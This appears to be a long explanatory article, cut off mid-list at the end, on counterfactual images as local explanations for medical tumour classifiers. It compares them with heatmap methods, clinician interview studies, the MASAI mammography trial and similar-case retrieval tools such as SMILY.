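# Counterfactual images as explanations of single decisions by tumour classifiers

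## Tumour classifiers and the explanation of a single decision

A tumour classifier is a program that takes a medical image and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1, for how strongly the image resembles the tumour images in its training data. The image may be a slice of a brain MRI, a mammogram, a stained tissue slide under the microscope or a photograph of a mole. Doctors often want to know why a particular image got its number. A counterfactual image can help explain this. It is a slightly altered version of the same image that the classifier labels differently, so a doctor can compare the two and see what the decision depended on. The usual explanation today is a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the image, and the argument for counterfactual images starts with the information that heatmaps leave out.

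### From image to label

In 2022 Rafferty, Nenutil and Rajan, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Breast Tumour Classification*, described a small classifier that will do as an example. It takes a mammogram of 227 by 227 pixels, passes the pixel values through an eight-layer neural network and returns a decimal, where 0 stands for benign and 1 for malignant. To get from the decimal to a label somebody has to choose a threshold, and the researchers chose 0.5. If x is the image, f(x) its score and t the threshold, the label is "malignant" when f(x) is at least t and "benign" otherwise. A mammogram with a score of 0.62 is therefore malignant at t = 0.5 and benign at t = 0.7, though nothing about the breast has changed. (Nor does 0.62 mean a 62% chance of cancer, unless someone has checked the scores against real outcomes and adjusted them.)

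The choice of threshold matters because the two possible mistakes harm patients differently. A false positive is a healthy patient whom the classifier flags, and who then faces more scans, perhaps a biopsy, and weeks of worry. A false negative is a tumour that the classifier passes as healthy, and it may keep growing undetected. Lowering t catches more tumours but also flags more healthy people, and raising it does the reverse. NDTV's *The Machine Can Read Scans, But It Can't Read Patients*, an opinion piece by a radiation oncologist, gives an example from tuberculosis screening. A chest X-ray tool in a Lima hospital caught nine in ten cases, but it also flagged two thirds of the people without the disease, each of whom then needed a sputum test and a repeat film.

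For misses there is a tumour example. Blake, Chockler and colleagues (2023), in *MRxaI*, ran a brain MRI classifier on 1,370 slices in which a radiologist had outlined a tumour, and it missed 118 of them, about 9%. (Each patient had between 20 and 88 slices, so a missed slice is not necessarily a missed patient.)

### Why neither the weights nor the accuracy gives a reason

Blake and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a standard network design with roughly 25 million weights, which are numbers that the training procedure repeatedly adjusts until the scores fit the labels in the training data. The first layer multiplies small patches of pixels by weights and adds up the products, the next layer does much the same to the results, and so on until a single score remains. Anyone who has the weights can repeat this arithmetic exactly. The arithmetic is a complete account of how the score came about,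 but it is useless as a reason, because no weight or small group of weights has to correspond to anything a radiologist has a word for, such as a ragged margin or a dense mass.

A high average accuracy doesn't show whether a single decision is right. The mammogram classifier labelled 54 of its 56 test images correctly (96.43%), but a woman whose mammogram has just come back "malignant" wants to know whether hers is like the 54 or like the other two. The figure is also less certain than its two decimal places suggest, since the same network labelled only 49 of 56 images correctly in the set that the researchers had kept for tuning.

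Averages can also hide a complete failure on one diagnosis. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares four vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, on 432 chest X-rays that show a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). Two of the models missed every case. They generated fluent anatomical prose that ruled it out, which is a reason not to take a model's written explanations at face value.

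### Kinds of explanation

A global explanation describes how a classifier behaves over many images, for example that a skin-cancer classifier tends to give higher scores to photographs with a ruler in them. The ruler is a shortcut, meaning a feature that goes with the diagnosis in the training data but is not a sign of disease. It goes with the diagnosis because doctors measure the moles that worry them. A local explanation covers one decision on one image, called the query image, such as why a particular mole scored 0.81. The finding about rulers can't explain a patient's score if their photograph has no ruler in it.

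Local explanations come in several forms. A heatmap, or saliency map, colours the regions that most influenced the score, so that a doctor sees, say, a brain slice with a red patch over the left temporal lobe. An example-based explanation shows other images instead. Beside the photograph of the mole it might put five earlier moles that the classifier scored alike, each with its biopsy result. A counterfactual image belongs to the example-based kind, except that the other image is an edited copy of the patient's own: the same mole with a smoother border, say, which the classifier now labels benign. (How small the edit must be, and by what measure, needs a proper definition.)

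### How heatmaps work

Some heatmap methods need access to the inside of the network. Blake and colleagues describe Grad-CAM as the one that medical imaging researchers use most. It works on the network's last convolutional layer, where the image has become a stack of coarse grids, each responding to some pattern. Write A_k(i, j) for the value of grid k at cell (i, j). Grad-CAM first computes a weight α_k for each grid, which is the average rate at which the score would rise if the values in that grid rose a little. Then it adds the grids up:

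heat(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k · A_k(i, j))

Finally, Grad-CAM stretches the result over the original image, which loses detail. Blake and colleagues cite a brain MRI network whose last grid had 3 by 3 cells for an image of 120 by 120 pixels, so each cell of the heat map covered 1,600 pixels. Even so, *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM and its predecessor, class activation mapping, are still the default on chest X-rays.

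Other methods treat the network as a sealed box, change the image many times over and record what happens to the score.

- LIME cuts the image into segments and blanks out random sets of them. It then fits a simple model, often a linear one, that predicts the network's output from which segments remain, and it counts the versions closest to the original most heavily. The segments with the largest coefficients are the explanation.
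- RISE multiplies the image by a large number of random masks. A pixel's importance is the average score of the masked images in which that pixel stayed visible.
- SHAP borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The players here are segments. One reveals them in random order, notes how far the score moves as each appears, and averages over many orders. An exact answer would need every combination of segments (with 50 segments, more than a quadrillion), so SHAP approximates.

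### Three methods on the same mammograms

All three methods are meant to measure roughly the same thing, how much each part of the image contributes to the score, so they should broadly agree when applied to the same network and image. Rafferty and colleagues checked this on their 56 test mammograms. For each image, they counted the pixels in LIME's six most important segments, took the same number of top pixels from RISE and from SHAP, and measured how many the lists had in common.

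The overlap averaged 28% for LIME and RISE, 25% for LIME and SHAP, and 22% for RISE and SHAP. All three methods shared 9.5%. On at least one mammogram, RISE and SHAP had no top pixels in common. The researchers also compared how the methods ranked the pixels, using Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. LIME and SHAP had a correlation of 0.15 over the full image, and the other two pairs were near zero.

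They then showed ten of the images to two radiologists, who scored each explanation from 0 (completely different from their own opinion) to 3 (complete agreement). Neither radiologist gave any explanation a 3. Of the 60 scores, 30 were 0 and only six were 2. Rafferty and colleagues conclude that RISE did best, but only the first radiologist's scores support that ranking. The first gave RISE 11 points in all and SHAP 6, while the second gave RISE 4 and SHAP 7. The radiologists' complaints are more informative than the ranking. They said the highlighted patches were fragments scattered over the image, which never covered the whole tumour and bore no relation to the features a radiologist uses, such as the shape and margin of a mass or the density of the tissue.

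The study is small and uses a borrowed network and low-resolution pictures, and some of the disagreement comes from format, since LIME marks a segment as either in or out while RISE grades every pixel. A deeper problem with the comparison to medical truth is that Rafferty and colleagues assume a heatmap that misses the tumour must be bad because the classifier was accurate. Such a heatmap could instead correctly show that the classifier was using something other than the tumour. All three methods highlighted the black background on the same images, mostly those with irregular breast shapes, as one would expect if the network was using the background. The researchers acknowledge the assumption and plan to test it with more models. Whatever the network was using, a doctor given the LIME picture would have understood the decision differently from one given the SHAP picture.

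None of the three is reliably the best, either. Blake and colleagues measured the overlap between heatmaps and the radiologist's tumour outline with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas (1 is a perfect match, 0 is none). On their brain slices, Grad-CAM averaged 0.33, SHAP 0.27, LIME 0.16 and RISE, supposedly the preferred method for mammograms, 0.10. The best result, 0.42, came from ReX, which searches for a small set of pixels that is enough by itself to produce the same label. They ran all the methods on default settings because a clinician wouldn't know how to tune them.

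### Heatmaps against the regions that radiologists mark

Most of the larger comparisons use chest X-rays. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School and his colleagues tested seven heatmap methods on ten kinds of finding in a 2022 study, recounted in Eurasia Review's *Common Approach To Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready For Prime Time*. Two experienced radiologists drew the reference outlines, as AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'* describes. The heatmaps were consistently worse than human radiologists at locating disease, and Rajpurkar concluded that they are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". *XBench* (2025) found a similar weakness in newer vision-language models, whose localisation got much worse when the lesion was small or diffuse. This is a problem for explaining decisions about early tumours.

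The New Indian Express reports that a team under Parameswari Krishnamurthy at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad compared the heatmaps of four vision-language models (MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5) with regions that radiologists had identified, in a 2026 study accepted by MICCAI, a major conference on medical image computing. MAIRA-2 had the best overlap. But overlap is limited evidence that a heatmap depends on the patient's image, because diseases tend to occur in particular places. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, in *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), the team also scored simple anatomical templates, which mark where a finding sits on average and ignore the individual patient. On typical cases the models' heatmaps were no more accurate than the templates. MAIRA-2 and MedGemma showed localisation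 that depended on the actual image only on atypical cases, where the finding departed clearly from the average picture.

So a heatmap can cover the diseased area without having much to do with this patient's disease. The study's principal investigator, Syed Faizan, told The New Indian Express that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heat, since localisation got worse when the team withheld the diagnostic information. If he is right, a wrong diagnosis could come with a plausible heatmap. Two radiologists also judged heatmaps for 124 cases and preferred MedGemma's to MAIRA-2's. The researchers suggest that a broader area of heat suits readers who also want to inspect the tissue around a lesion. If so, radiologists can prefer a heatmap for reasons other than its measured accuracy.

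How far this carries over to tumour classifiers is uncertain, because vision-language models are a different kind of model. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) reports results for both kinds. On one set of X-rays, MedGemma directed less of its attention to the box around the true finding (3.7%) than to boxes placed at random elsewhere (about 5%). This seems at odds with MedGemma's better results in Hyderabad, though the two studies used different measures. On another set, no method for vision-language models put more than 22% of its heat inside the radiologist's outline. However, two ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays beat a shuffled control on every measure, so heatmaps of ordinary classifiers do carry some information about where the disease is.

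### What a better heatmap would still leave out

Even a heat map that always highlighted the right place might not show which feature there produced the score. Suppose a radiologist looks at a mammogram with a red patch over a mass she has already seen. She can't tell whether the score came from the mass's ragged margin, its density or the metal clip that a surgeon left beside it, because the patch covers all three. Heat maps also don't always show which class the highlighted region supports. Rafferty and colleagues point to earlier work in which the maps for different classes on the same image were virtually identical, so the same map would have explained "malignant" and "benign" equally well.

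Methods that blank out parts of the image come closer to testing what would change the classifier's answer, but they do so with images that no scanner produces. Blake and colleagues warn that brain scans all look much alike, and that a network trained on them may overreact to a blanked-out patch or fail entirely. A drop in the score may therefore mean that the hidden tissue mattered, or only that the network was never trained on images with blanked-out patches.

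Heatmaps are good at catching gross shortcuts. Researchers at IIIT Hyderabad's *ai in medical imaging* blog queried COVID-19 classifiers with very high reported accuracy and found that, in many cases, a positive decision was based on a region outside the lungs. Even a coarse heatmap can reveal this problem. The same group then designed a model to rely on the outer parts of the lungs, where COVID pneumonia usually sits, and showed that modifying that region could change the decision. Unlike a heatmap, this test connects a particular change in the image with a change in the decision.

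A counterfactual image also makes sense for decisions that heatmaps handle badly. Blake and colleagues left every tumour-free slice out of their comparison, arguing that nobody has clearly defined what an explanation of a negative result would be. They also left out the 118 missed tumours, since the classifier had labelled those negative too. A doctor would badly want an explanation in those cases. An altered copy of one of those slices, with the tumour made just bright enough to push the score over the threshold, would at least show her how far the classifier was from catching it.

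## Who needs a single decision explained, and what for

Suppose a classifier labels a mammogram "benign", with a score well below its threshold, but the radiologist reading the same image sees a mass. She has a few minutes to decide whether the patient can wait until the next screening round or must come back for more tests. An explanation of the classifier's decision could help her, but she needs other things too. Other people who depend on the classifier, from the patient to the regulator, have different needs. There is also a serious argument that nobody needs the explanation if someone has tested the classifier properly.

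### A mass that the classifier calls benign

Before she overrules the classifier or gives way to it, the radiologist has to find out roughly the following:

- Did the classifier score the right picture? A missing view, a blurred image or a mix-up of left and right would end the dispute at once.
- How far below the threshold was the score? With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.48 and 0.03 both produce "benign", but the first is nearly a coin toss if the classifier is calibrated, that is, if its scores match real outcomes.
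- How often does it miss masses of this kind, in women of this age and with tissue this dense?
- Did the score depend on the mass at all?
- What does she know that the classifier had no access to? She can look up last year's mammogram and ask about a lump that the woman has felt.
- What would each mistake cost, and is there a quick test, such as an ultrasound, that would settle the matter without anyone understanding the classifier?

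Only the question of whether the score depended on the mass requires a local explanation. Accuracy figures can show whether the classifier often misses such masses, if someone has broken the figures down finely enough. The other questions concern calibration, record-keeping and medical judgement.

A counterfactual image would directly test whether the score depends on the mass, by showing her the same mammogram altered until the label changed. If making the margin of the mass slightly more ragged changes the label, the score depends on the mass, and the classifier's output was close to matching her judgement. If the mass can be made as ragged as any cancer without changing the score, the "benign" label is no evidence about the mass.

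### What each person wants to know

Radiologists, pathologists and dermatologists are responsible for their diagnoses, so they want to know whether to accept the classifier's decision on a particular image. Graziani, Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues (2021), in *Sharpening Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations for Histopathology*, note that pathologists are accountable for the reports they sign and may be wary of even a very good classifier if they can't follow its decisions. They adapted LIME to tissue slides by using the outlines of cell nuclei as its segments, and showed the result to five experts in digital pathology. These experts use such pictures to understand a model, particularly when its diagnosis differs from their own. Three of the five found the new version easier to understand than ordinary LIME or Grad-CAM, and two said the explanations raised their confidence in the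 model's decisions. However, the sample was very small, all five had worked with such networks before, and more confidence helps only when the decision is right. Plass, Kargl and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability and causability in digital pathology*, want pathologists to be able to ask the software "what-if" questions, which is close to asking for counterfactuals.

A dermatologist can cut out a suspicious mole and send it to a pathologist, who can identify a false alarm whatever the classifier's reasons were. An explanation is more useful to her when the classifier labels the mole "benign" and she is inclined to leave it in place.

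Oncologists and surgeons who treat patients often work from the report rather than the image, and they want to know how far they can rely on the result when choosing a treatment. A certainty figure and evidence from similar patients would help them more than an altered slide that they have never learned to read. Discoveries in Health Policy (2025), a blog, quotes the conclusions of a survey of 101 US oncologists, who were positive about digital and computational pathology, though few used it yet. The conclusions list education, regulatory approval, and collaboration with pathologists and drug companies as ways to overcome the barriers, but don't include explanations of single results.

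A patient wants to know why she has to come back, how likely she is to have cancer, and whether a person has looked at her picture. A local explanation could help explain the recall, but she needs the radiologist's reason for it, and the classifier's reason matters only as far as the radiologist relied on it. A copy of her own mammogram with a tumour drawn in could also frighten her badly. Ploug and Holm (2025) argue in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests.

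A hospital choosing a system needs to know how well the classifier will do on its own patients, with its own scanners and staff. Only accuracy figures can show that, and the hospital has no single decision to explain. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that a sepsis prediction model already used in hospitals had an area under the curve of only 0.63 in an independent check. This is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing. An explanation of one alarm wouldn't have revealed the model's poor performance.

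Developers care about a single wrong decision because its cause may affect thousands of other images. If removing the ruler from one photograph of a mole changes the predicted label, the classifier may be using rulers as a shortcut. Developers can test this hypothesis by removing rulers from the whole data set to see whether they affect the classifier's decisions generally.

A regulator or outside auditor mostly asks the hospital's question on behalf of everyone: how accurate is the classifier, for which patients, and does it stay that way after an update? Single decisions come up after something has gone wrong. An auditor then needs the score, the software version and a record of what the radiologist had on her screen, and a local explanation may help to establish whether a shortcut played a part. (What the law requires anyone to explain is a separate matter.)

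### What clinicians say when researchers ask them

For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department, for 45 to 60 minutes each. They gave the clinicians a hypothetical case. In the intensive-care version, software that monitors a patient's vital signs warns of an imminent cardiac arrest, which the doctor had not suspected. The doctor therefore disagrees with the software, much as the radiologist does about the mass, and has even less time.

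The clinicians saw an explanation mainly as a way to justify their own decisions, for instance to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which features had driven the prediction so they could compare them with their own judgement. Overall accuracy wasn't enough. They asked for a certainty score with each prediction, and suggested that the software could report a result only when its certainty was very high. They could accept a model that fell short in accuracy if it was clear why. A senior emergency doctor said "we are going to be nervous" if the model departed from the clinical protocol and nobody knew why. The clinicians would keep using a tool if they repeatedly saw it turn out right on their own patients.

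Tonekaboni and colleagues conclude that counterfactual explanations are neither informative nor usable in intensive care, where doctors have extremely little time to act, and that they overload the doctor. They conclude the same about showing similar patients. The clinicians did see a use for similar patients when the task is to find a diagnosis, but they pointed out that patients with the same outcome can arrive at it in very different ways.

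*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes reading mammograms as interpreting hundreds of images a week, most of them without any sign of cancer. A radiologist can't study a counterfactual image for each one, but she might have time for the few on which she and the classifier disagree.

Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, asked about counterfactuals more directly. They interviewed 11 Dutch clinicians, from fields including radiology, oncology and surgery, for half an hour each. Using a toy example based on a table of patient data, not an image, they showed the clinicians three kinds of explanation: a bar chart of SHAP scores, a counterfactual, and a set of short weighted rules. The clinicians tended to prefer the SHAP chart because they could take it in at a glance. Two of the ten who discussed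 it said they already knew this kind of chart, which may have biased them. But the chart's simplicity made some clinicians suspicious, and one found it "not believable" for a complex decision.

The counterfactual took longer to understand, but it gave more insight because it showed the effect of changing something. The interviews also produced some good objections. A change that alters the model's prediction may not change the patient's real prognosis. Looking at a counterfactual also amounts to looking at somebody else instead of the actual patient, and it is unclear why this one should be shown out of endless possible patients.

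The objection that a counterfactual shows somebody else is much weaker for images. Changing the age and blood pressure in a table describes a different person, whereas an altered mammogram still shows the same woman's breast with part of it changed. The objection that the choice of counterfactual is arbitrary is stronger for images, because there are vastly more ways to alter the 51,529 pixels of a small mammogram than a dozen entries in a table.

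Much of what the clinicians wanted was a global account of the model rather than an explanation of a single decision. In about half of the interviews, they brought up the model's background unprompted, such as its training data, validation and sample size. Röber and colleagues cite an earlier interview study by Cai and colleagues that is closer to tumour classifiers. There, pathologists working on AI-assisted diagnosis of prostate cancer also wanted global information. They asked how conservative or liberal the tool's decisions tended to be and what data it was trained on.

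Three of eight Dutch clinicians said that trust comes automatically once a device has passed its tests and been approved, as it does with laboratory equipment whose workings they don't know. But one clinician distinguished trust from responsibility, because a doctor can trust a device and still have to answer for a decision "when it's not your own thought". That responsibility is probably the best reason in either study for wanting a local explanation, since more accuracy figures wouldn't obviously help with it.

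Neither study can show how common these views are. The Toronto clinicians were a convenience sample who already knew about clinical machine learning, and people with strong opinions on the subject were probably more likely to accept the Dutch invitation. Neither study included patients. The wider literature is not much help either. Röber and colleagues cite a review of 512 articles on explainable AI, of which almost 60% contained no evaluation of any kind and only 8% contained a qualitative evaluation with experts in the field.

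### The case for testing instead of explaining

A doctor who orders a blood test doesn't ask how the analyser produced the number, because somebody has checked the analyser against samples with known values. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make a similar case against explanations in medical AI, as the philosopher Alex John London had in 2019. They review current explanation techniques and describe failures that can cause problems when a doctor is deciding about an individual patient. They recommend rigorous validation instead, both internal (on held-back data from the same source as the training data) and external (on data from elsewhere), and caution against requiring explainability for clinical use.

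Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* summarises a related objection that Babic and colleagues raised in *Science* the same year. They argue that with an explanation added afterwards, the opaque network still makes the decision, but the doctor wrongly believes she understands it better. They call this "ersatz understanding". Counterfactual images may be more likely to produce this than most explanations, since a realistic picture is persuasive whether or not it is correct.

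The strongest evidence that testing can be enough comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI support. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) describes the procedure in the AI group. A commercial system, Transpara 1.7, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For examinations scored 8 or higher, they could also see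 marks on the suspicious spots after first reading the images without them.

The trial's results didn't depend on anyone knowing how Transpara arrives at a score. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The researchers had decided beforehand that AI support would pass if the trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI support passed narrowly, but the trial didn't establish that it reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.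 Sánchez adds that, in an earlier analysis of the trial, the reading workload fell by 44%.

Studies without randomisation also found higher detection rates with AI support. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens against 7.0 in Denmark's national programme, and 6.7 against 5.7 in a German study of 463,094 women. In July 2026 an expert panel wrote, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, that the MASAI results confirm the role of AI-supported reading in the future of mammography screening. The panel also takes the extra cancers in the AI group, most of them small and invasive without spread to the lymph nodes, as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have harmed the woman). That interpretation seems premature because, as Sánchez points out, the trial measured neither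 overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

For a hospital or a regulator, a trial like this is more useful than any number of explained mammograms. It is much weaker as evidence that explanations are unnecessary, because it compared AI support with no AI support, not explained scores with unexplained ones. The AI also marked suspicious spots, which is a crude form of local explanation, and the trial can't separate the effect of the marks from that of the scores. Radiologists made every decision to recall a woman, so 80.5% is the sensitivity of radiologists working with Transpara under a particular set of rules. All 16 radiologists read mammograms at one site, and all the images came from one make of scanner.

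Validation also goes out of date. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version used in the trial with version 2.1. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, against 87.1% for the older one. A hospital that installs the newer version is relying on a trial of a different classifier, even if the change looks like an improvement.

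### When the average doesn't settle the case

The radiologist with the mass could know all of these results by heart and still not know what to do. Some rough arithmetic shows how far they take her. In the MASAI group without AI, 24.8% of the women whom radiologists recalled turned out to have cancer, so take her own suspicion to be 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. Now suppose that Transpara 1.7 scores the mammogram below 10. Of the cancers that screening finds, 12.9% score below 10 with this version. So do about 90% of healthy women, since the top level holds only a tenth of all examinations. A score below 10 is therefore 0.129 / 0.9 ≈ 0.14 times as likely if the mass is cancer as if it isn't, and her odds become

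1/3 × 0.14 ≈ 0.048,

which is a probability of about 5%. That is a long way down from 25%, but it is still about nine times the rate at which ordinary screening finds cancer, so she might well recall the woman anyway.

The answer changes if the mass is a hard one. Of the cancers that later surfaced as interval cancers, 55% had scored below 10. Putting 55% in place of 12.9% leaves her at about 17%. She can get both figures from validation studies, but not the knowledge of which one fits the mass in front of her. (The sum also treats her errors and the classifier's as independent, and if both find the same masses difficult, it is off by an unknown amount.)

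Both figures depend on the score reflecting the mass. If she could establish that the score would stay the same however malignant the mass became, the low score would be irrelevant to the mass, and she should go back to her estimate of 25%. A local explanation can therefore justify raising her estimate from 5% to 25%, but only if the explanation is correct. An explanation that looks equally convincing whether the classifier is right or wrong should not change her estimate, and it will do harm if it persuades her. Ghassemi and colleagues are right to worry about this. They think current explanations fail to meet the need to explain single decisions, and a trial average doesn't remove that need.

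Defenders of testing can also reply that she can settle the dispute without thinking about the classifier, by recalling the woman for an ultrasound or referring the mammogram to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists look at it again and decide together. MASAI allowed for such meetings. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which examinations above a set AI risk score went to a consensus conference even if the radiologists had not selected them. For mammograms this is a good reply, since more tests are fairly cheap and another reading is better than a doubtful explanation. A consensus meeting would also be a sensible place to try a counterfactual image, because it deals with few cases and has more time for each.

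The reply is weaker when the next test is dangerous. If a classifier calls a brain scan tumour-free and the radiologist disagrees, the only way to be sure may be a biopsy through the skull, and a surgeon's decision to operate could depend on whether the chance of a tumour is 5% or 25%.

Even in MASAI, the radiologist who saw a mass on a low-risk mammogram got the least information from the AI. Lång and colleagues restricted the AI's marks to scores of 8 and above, about 30% of examinations, to avoid disturbing the reading or causing more false positives. For the other 70%, she had only a low score and no indication of whether the mass had affected it. The low score may be harmful, since Sánchez cites experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI had missed a cancer.

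## From similar cases to the nearest image that changes the answer

A radiologist who wants to know whether a low score had anything to do with the mass could start by looking at other patients' images. Doctors already reason from earlier cases. In *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There*, Murtaza (2026) gives the example of a physician whose patient's fever or cough reminds him of an earlier patient and suggests which tests to order. Software can do something similar by searching an archive for the images most like the query image. To produce a counterfactual image, it has to look for the closest image with the other label instead of the same one. It also has to edit the patient's own image, because no archive is likely to hold an image that is close enough.

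### The most similar earlier case

Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, describe SMILY, a search tool they built at Google for pathologists. Its neural network turns each picture of tissue into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers that work like coordinates. Pictures that look alike get nearby coordinates, so SMILY looks for the stored pictures closest to the query image. It shows about 15 at a time, each with the diagnosis the earlier patient received.

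A picture of tissue has many features, and pathologists who tried SMILY found that it often matched ones with no bearing on the diagnosis. One pathologist called such a result "sort of a red herring". The researchers therefore let users steer the search by cropping the image, picking out good examples from the results, or moving a slider for a medical concept such as fused glands. The extent of fusion helps to separate Gleason grade 3 from grade 4 (Gleason grades indicate how severe a prostate cancer is likely to be). To make a slider, the researchers took pictures with and without fused glands and computed the direction in the embedding that best separates them. Moving the slider shifts the query image's coordinates in that direction, and SMILY then fetches the real pictures nearest to the new position. A pathologist could thus ask what tissue like this, but with more fusion, had turned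 out to be in real patients, which is already a what-if question. At its maximum, however, the slider also returned harmless supporting tissue whose small dots look a bit like fused glands.

Twelve pathologists then used SMILY on three prostate images each and an ordinary grid of search results on three others. Earlier pathologists had disagreed about all of these images. On a seven-point scale, the twelve rated the usefulness of the examples at 4.7 with SMILY and 3.7 with the grid, and the capability of the system at 6.0 with SMILY and 4.7 with the grid. All of them preferred SMILY. They trusted it more, but the researchers found no significant effect on the accuracy of their diagnoses, and with 72 readings could only have detected a large one. Some pathologists also felt reassured when each adjustment brought up more results in the category they already suspected. As Cai and colleagues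 acknowledge, this could be confirmation bias, because the user has steered the search towards that category.

SMILY isn't attached to a tumour classifier, and its network wasn't trained specifically on tissue, so its results show which images that network represents as similar. To explain a classifier's decision, the search would have to use coordinates from inside the classifier, so that the neighbours are the cases the classifier represents as similar. Suppose the ten nearest neighbours of the radiologist's mammogram, which shows a mass and was labelled "benign", all have equally dense tissue but no mass. That would suggest, but not establish, that the mass had little influence on the label. The neighbours share many other features with her image, and because they all have the same label, comparing them can't show what the label depends on.

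### The typical case and the closest case with the other label

Instead of a neighbour, the software can show a prototype, a typical case of a class. One way to choose prototypes is to find a small set of images whose distribution is as close as possible to that of the full data. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) give figures that suggest how much such a set captures of MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small pictures of handwritten digits. They gave each of the 10,000 test pictures the label of the closest of only 50 prototypes, and got 75.57% right. A neural network trained on the full training set got 98.93% right.

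A prototype can therefore show somebody which features a classifier associates with "malignant", but that is closer to a global explanation than a local one. The prototype of a melanoma might be large, ragged and multicoloured. A small early melanoma with a score of 0.55 resembles neither that prototype nor the one for a harmless mole, and doctors are most likely to want an explanation for difficult cases like this.

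The closest real image with the other label, called the nearest unlike neighbour, is more informative. The pathologists who helped to design SMILY asked for something very like it. When they had a diagnosis in mind, they wanted to see the most similar images from the other diagnoses, which one of them described as a safety net for the question "what else could this look like?" SMILY let them group the results by diagnosis for this purpose.

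The nearest unlike neighbour, the most similar archived image that the classifier labels differently, has the advantage of showing a real patient's mole. A pathologist examined it, so the label can be compared with the biopsy. However, the image differs from the query image in too many ways. The other mole may have a smoother border, but it also sits on darker skin, under a different lamp, with a hair across it, and any of these could be why the classifier labelled it differently. Delaney and colleagues note that early counterfactual methods used nearest unlike neighbours and depended heavily on the archive containing a close one. Archives often don't contain a close one for a rare tumour.

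There is also some evidence that laypeople don't get much from counterfactual images. Delaney and colleagues describe another experiment, by Cai and others, in which 1,150 people drew everyday objects and a classifier guessed what they were. When it guessed wrong, people who saw similar drawings from the same class, such as other avocados, understood the system better. Similar drawings from other classes, such as pears and potatoes, did not have this effect. These drawings may have surprised people, or the reason may be that people saw three different classes at once.

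### The patient's own image, edited

The usual definition of a counterfactual explanation comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). For a refused loan, the explanation might be that the bank would have lent the money if the applicant had earned £45,000 instead of £30,000, with everything else unchanged. The ideal explanation gives the smallest change that would reverse the decision, an idea they connect with the philosopher David Lewis's "closest possible world".

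For an image x, let x′ be any other image and d(x, x′) the distance between the two. The counterfactual image is then the solution to

minimise d(x, x′) over all x′ with label(x′) ≠ label(x).

Nobody can search all possible images one by one, so in practice the software minimises a single sum:

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the classifier's score for the edited image and y′ is the target score, such as 0.45 when the threshold is 0.5. The first term penalises an edited image whose score is far from the target, and the second penalises one that is far from the original. A small weight λ on the first term keeps the edited image close to the original but may leave the label unchanged, while a large λ changes the label but may make the edit bigger than necessary. Wachter and colleagues start with a low λ and raise it until the score is close enough to the target. Some later papers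 put the weight on the distance instead, so a large value has the opposite effect. The calculation works much like training, except that the network's weights stay fixed and the image changes.

The edited image isolates the difference between the two labels, which an archive of real cases cannot do. The skin, lighting and hair are the same in both pictures unless the classifier responds to them, so whatever differs is part of the explanation. But the edited mole never belonged to a patient, so no pathologist can examine it and there is no biopsy to check the classifier's "benign" label against.

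### What counts as close

Researchers judge counterfactuals by several properties. Validity means that the classifier gives the altered image the other label. Over many images, it is measured as a success rate. Delaney and colleagues cite a test in which Revise, a well-known method, failed on 22% of the MNIST digits. Proximity is how close the altered image is to the original under the chosen distance measure. Sparsity means that only a few features change, which makes the difference easier to describe. Plausibility means that the image looks like one that could come from a real patient.

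White, Ngan and colleagues (2023) note in *Contrastive counterfactual visual explanations with overdetermination* that many methods also require that a person could act on the advice. This requirement makes sense for loans, where it rules out telling an applicant to become younger. It is of little use for tumour images, because a patient cannot smooth the border of her mole, and a smoother border would not make a melanoma harmless.

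The distance d matters a great deal, and four versions are common:

- L1 adds up the sizes of all the changes. It favours a few large changes over many small ones.
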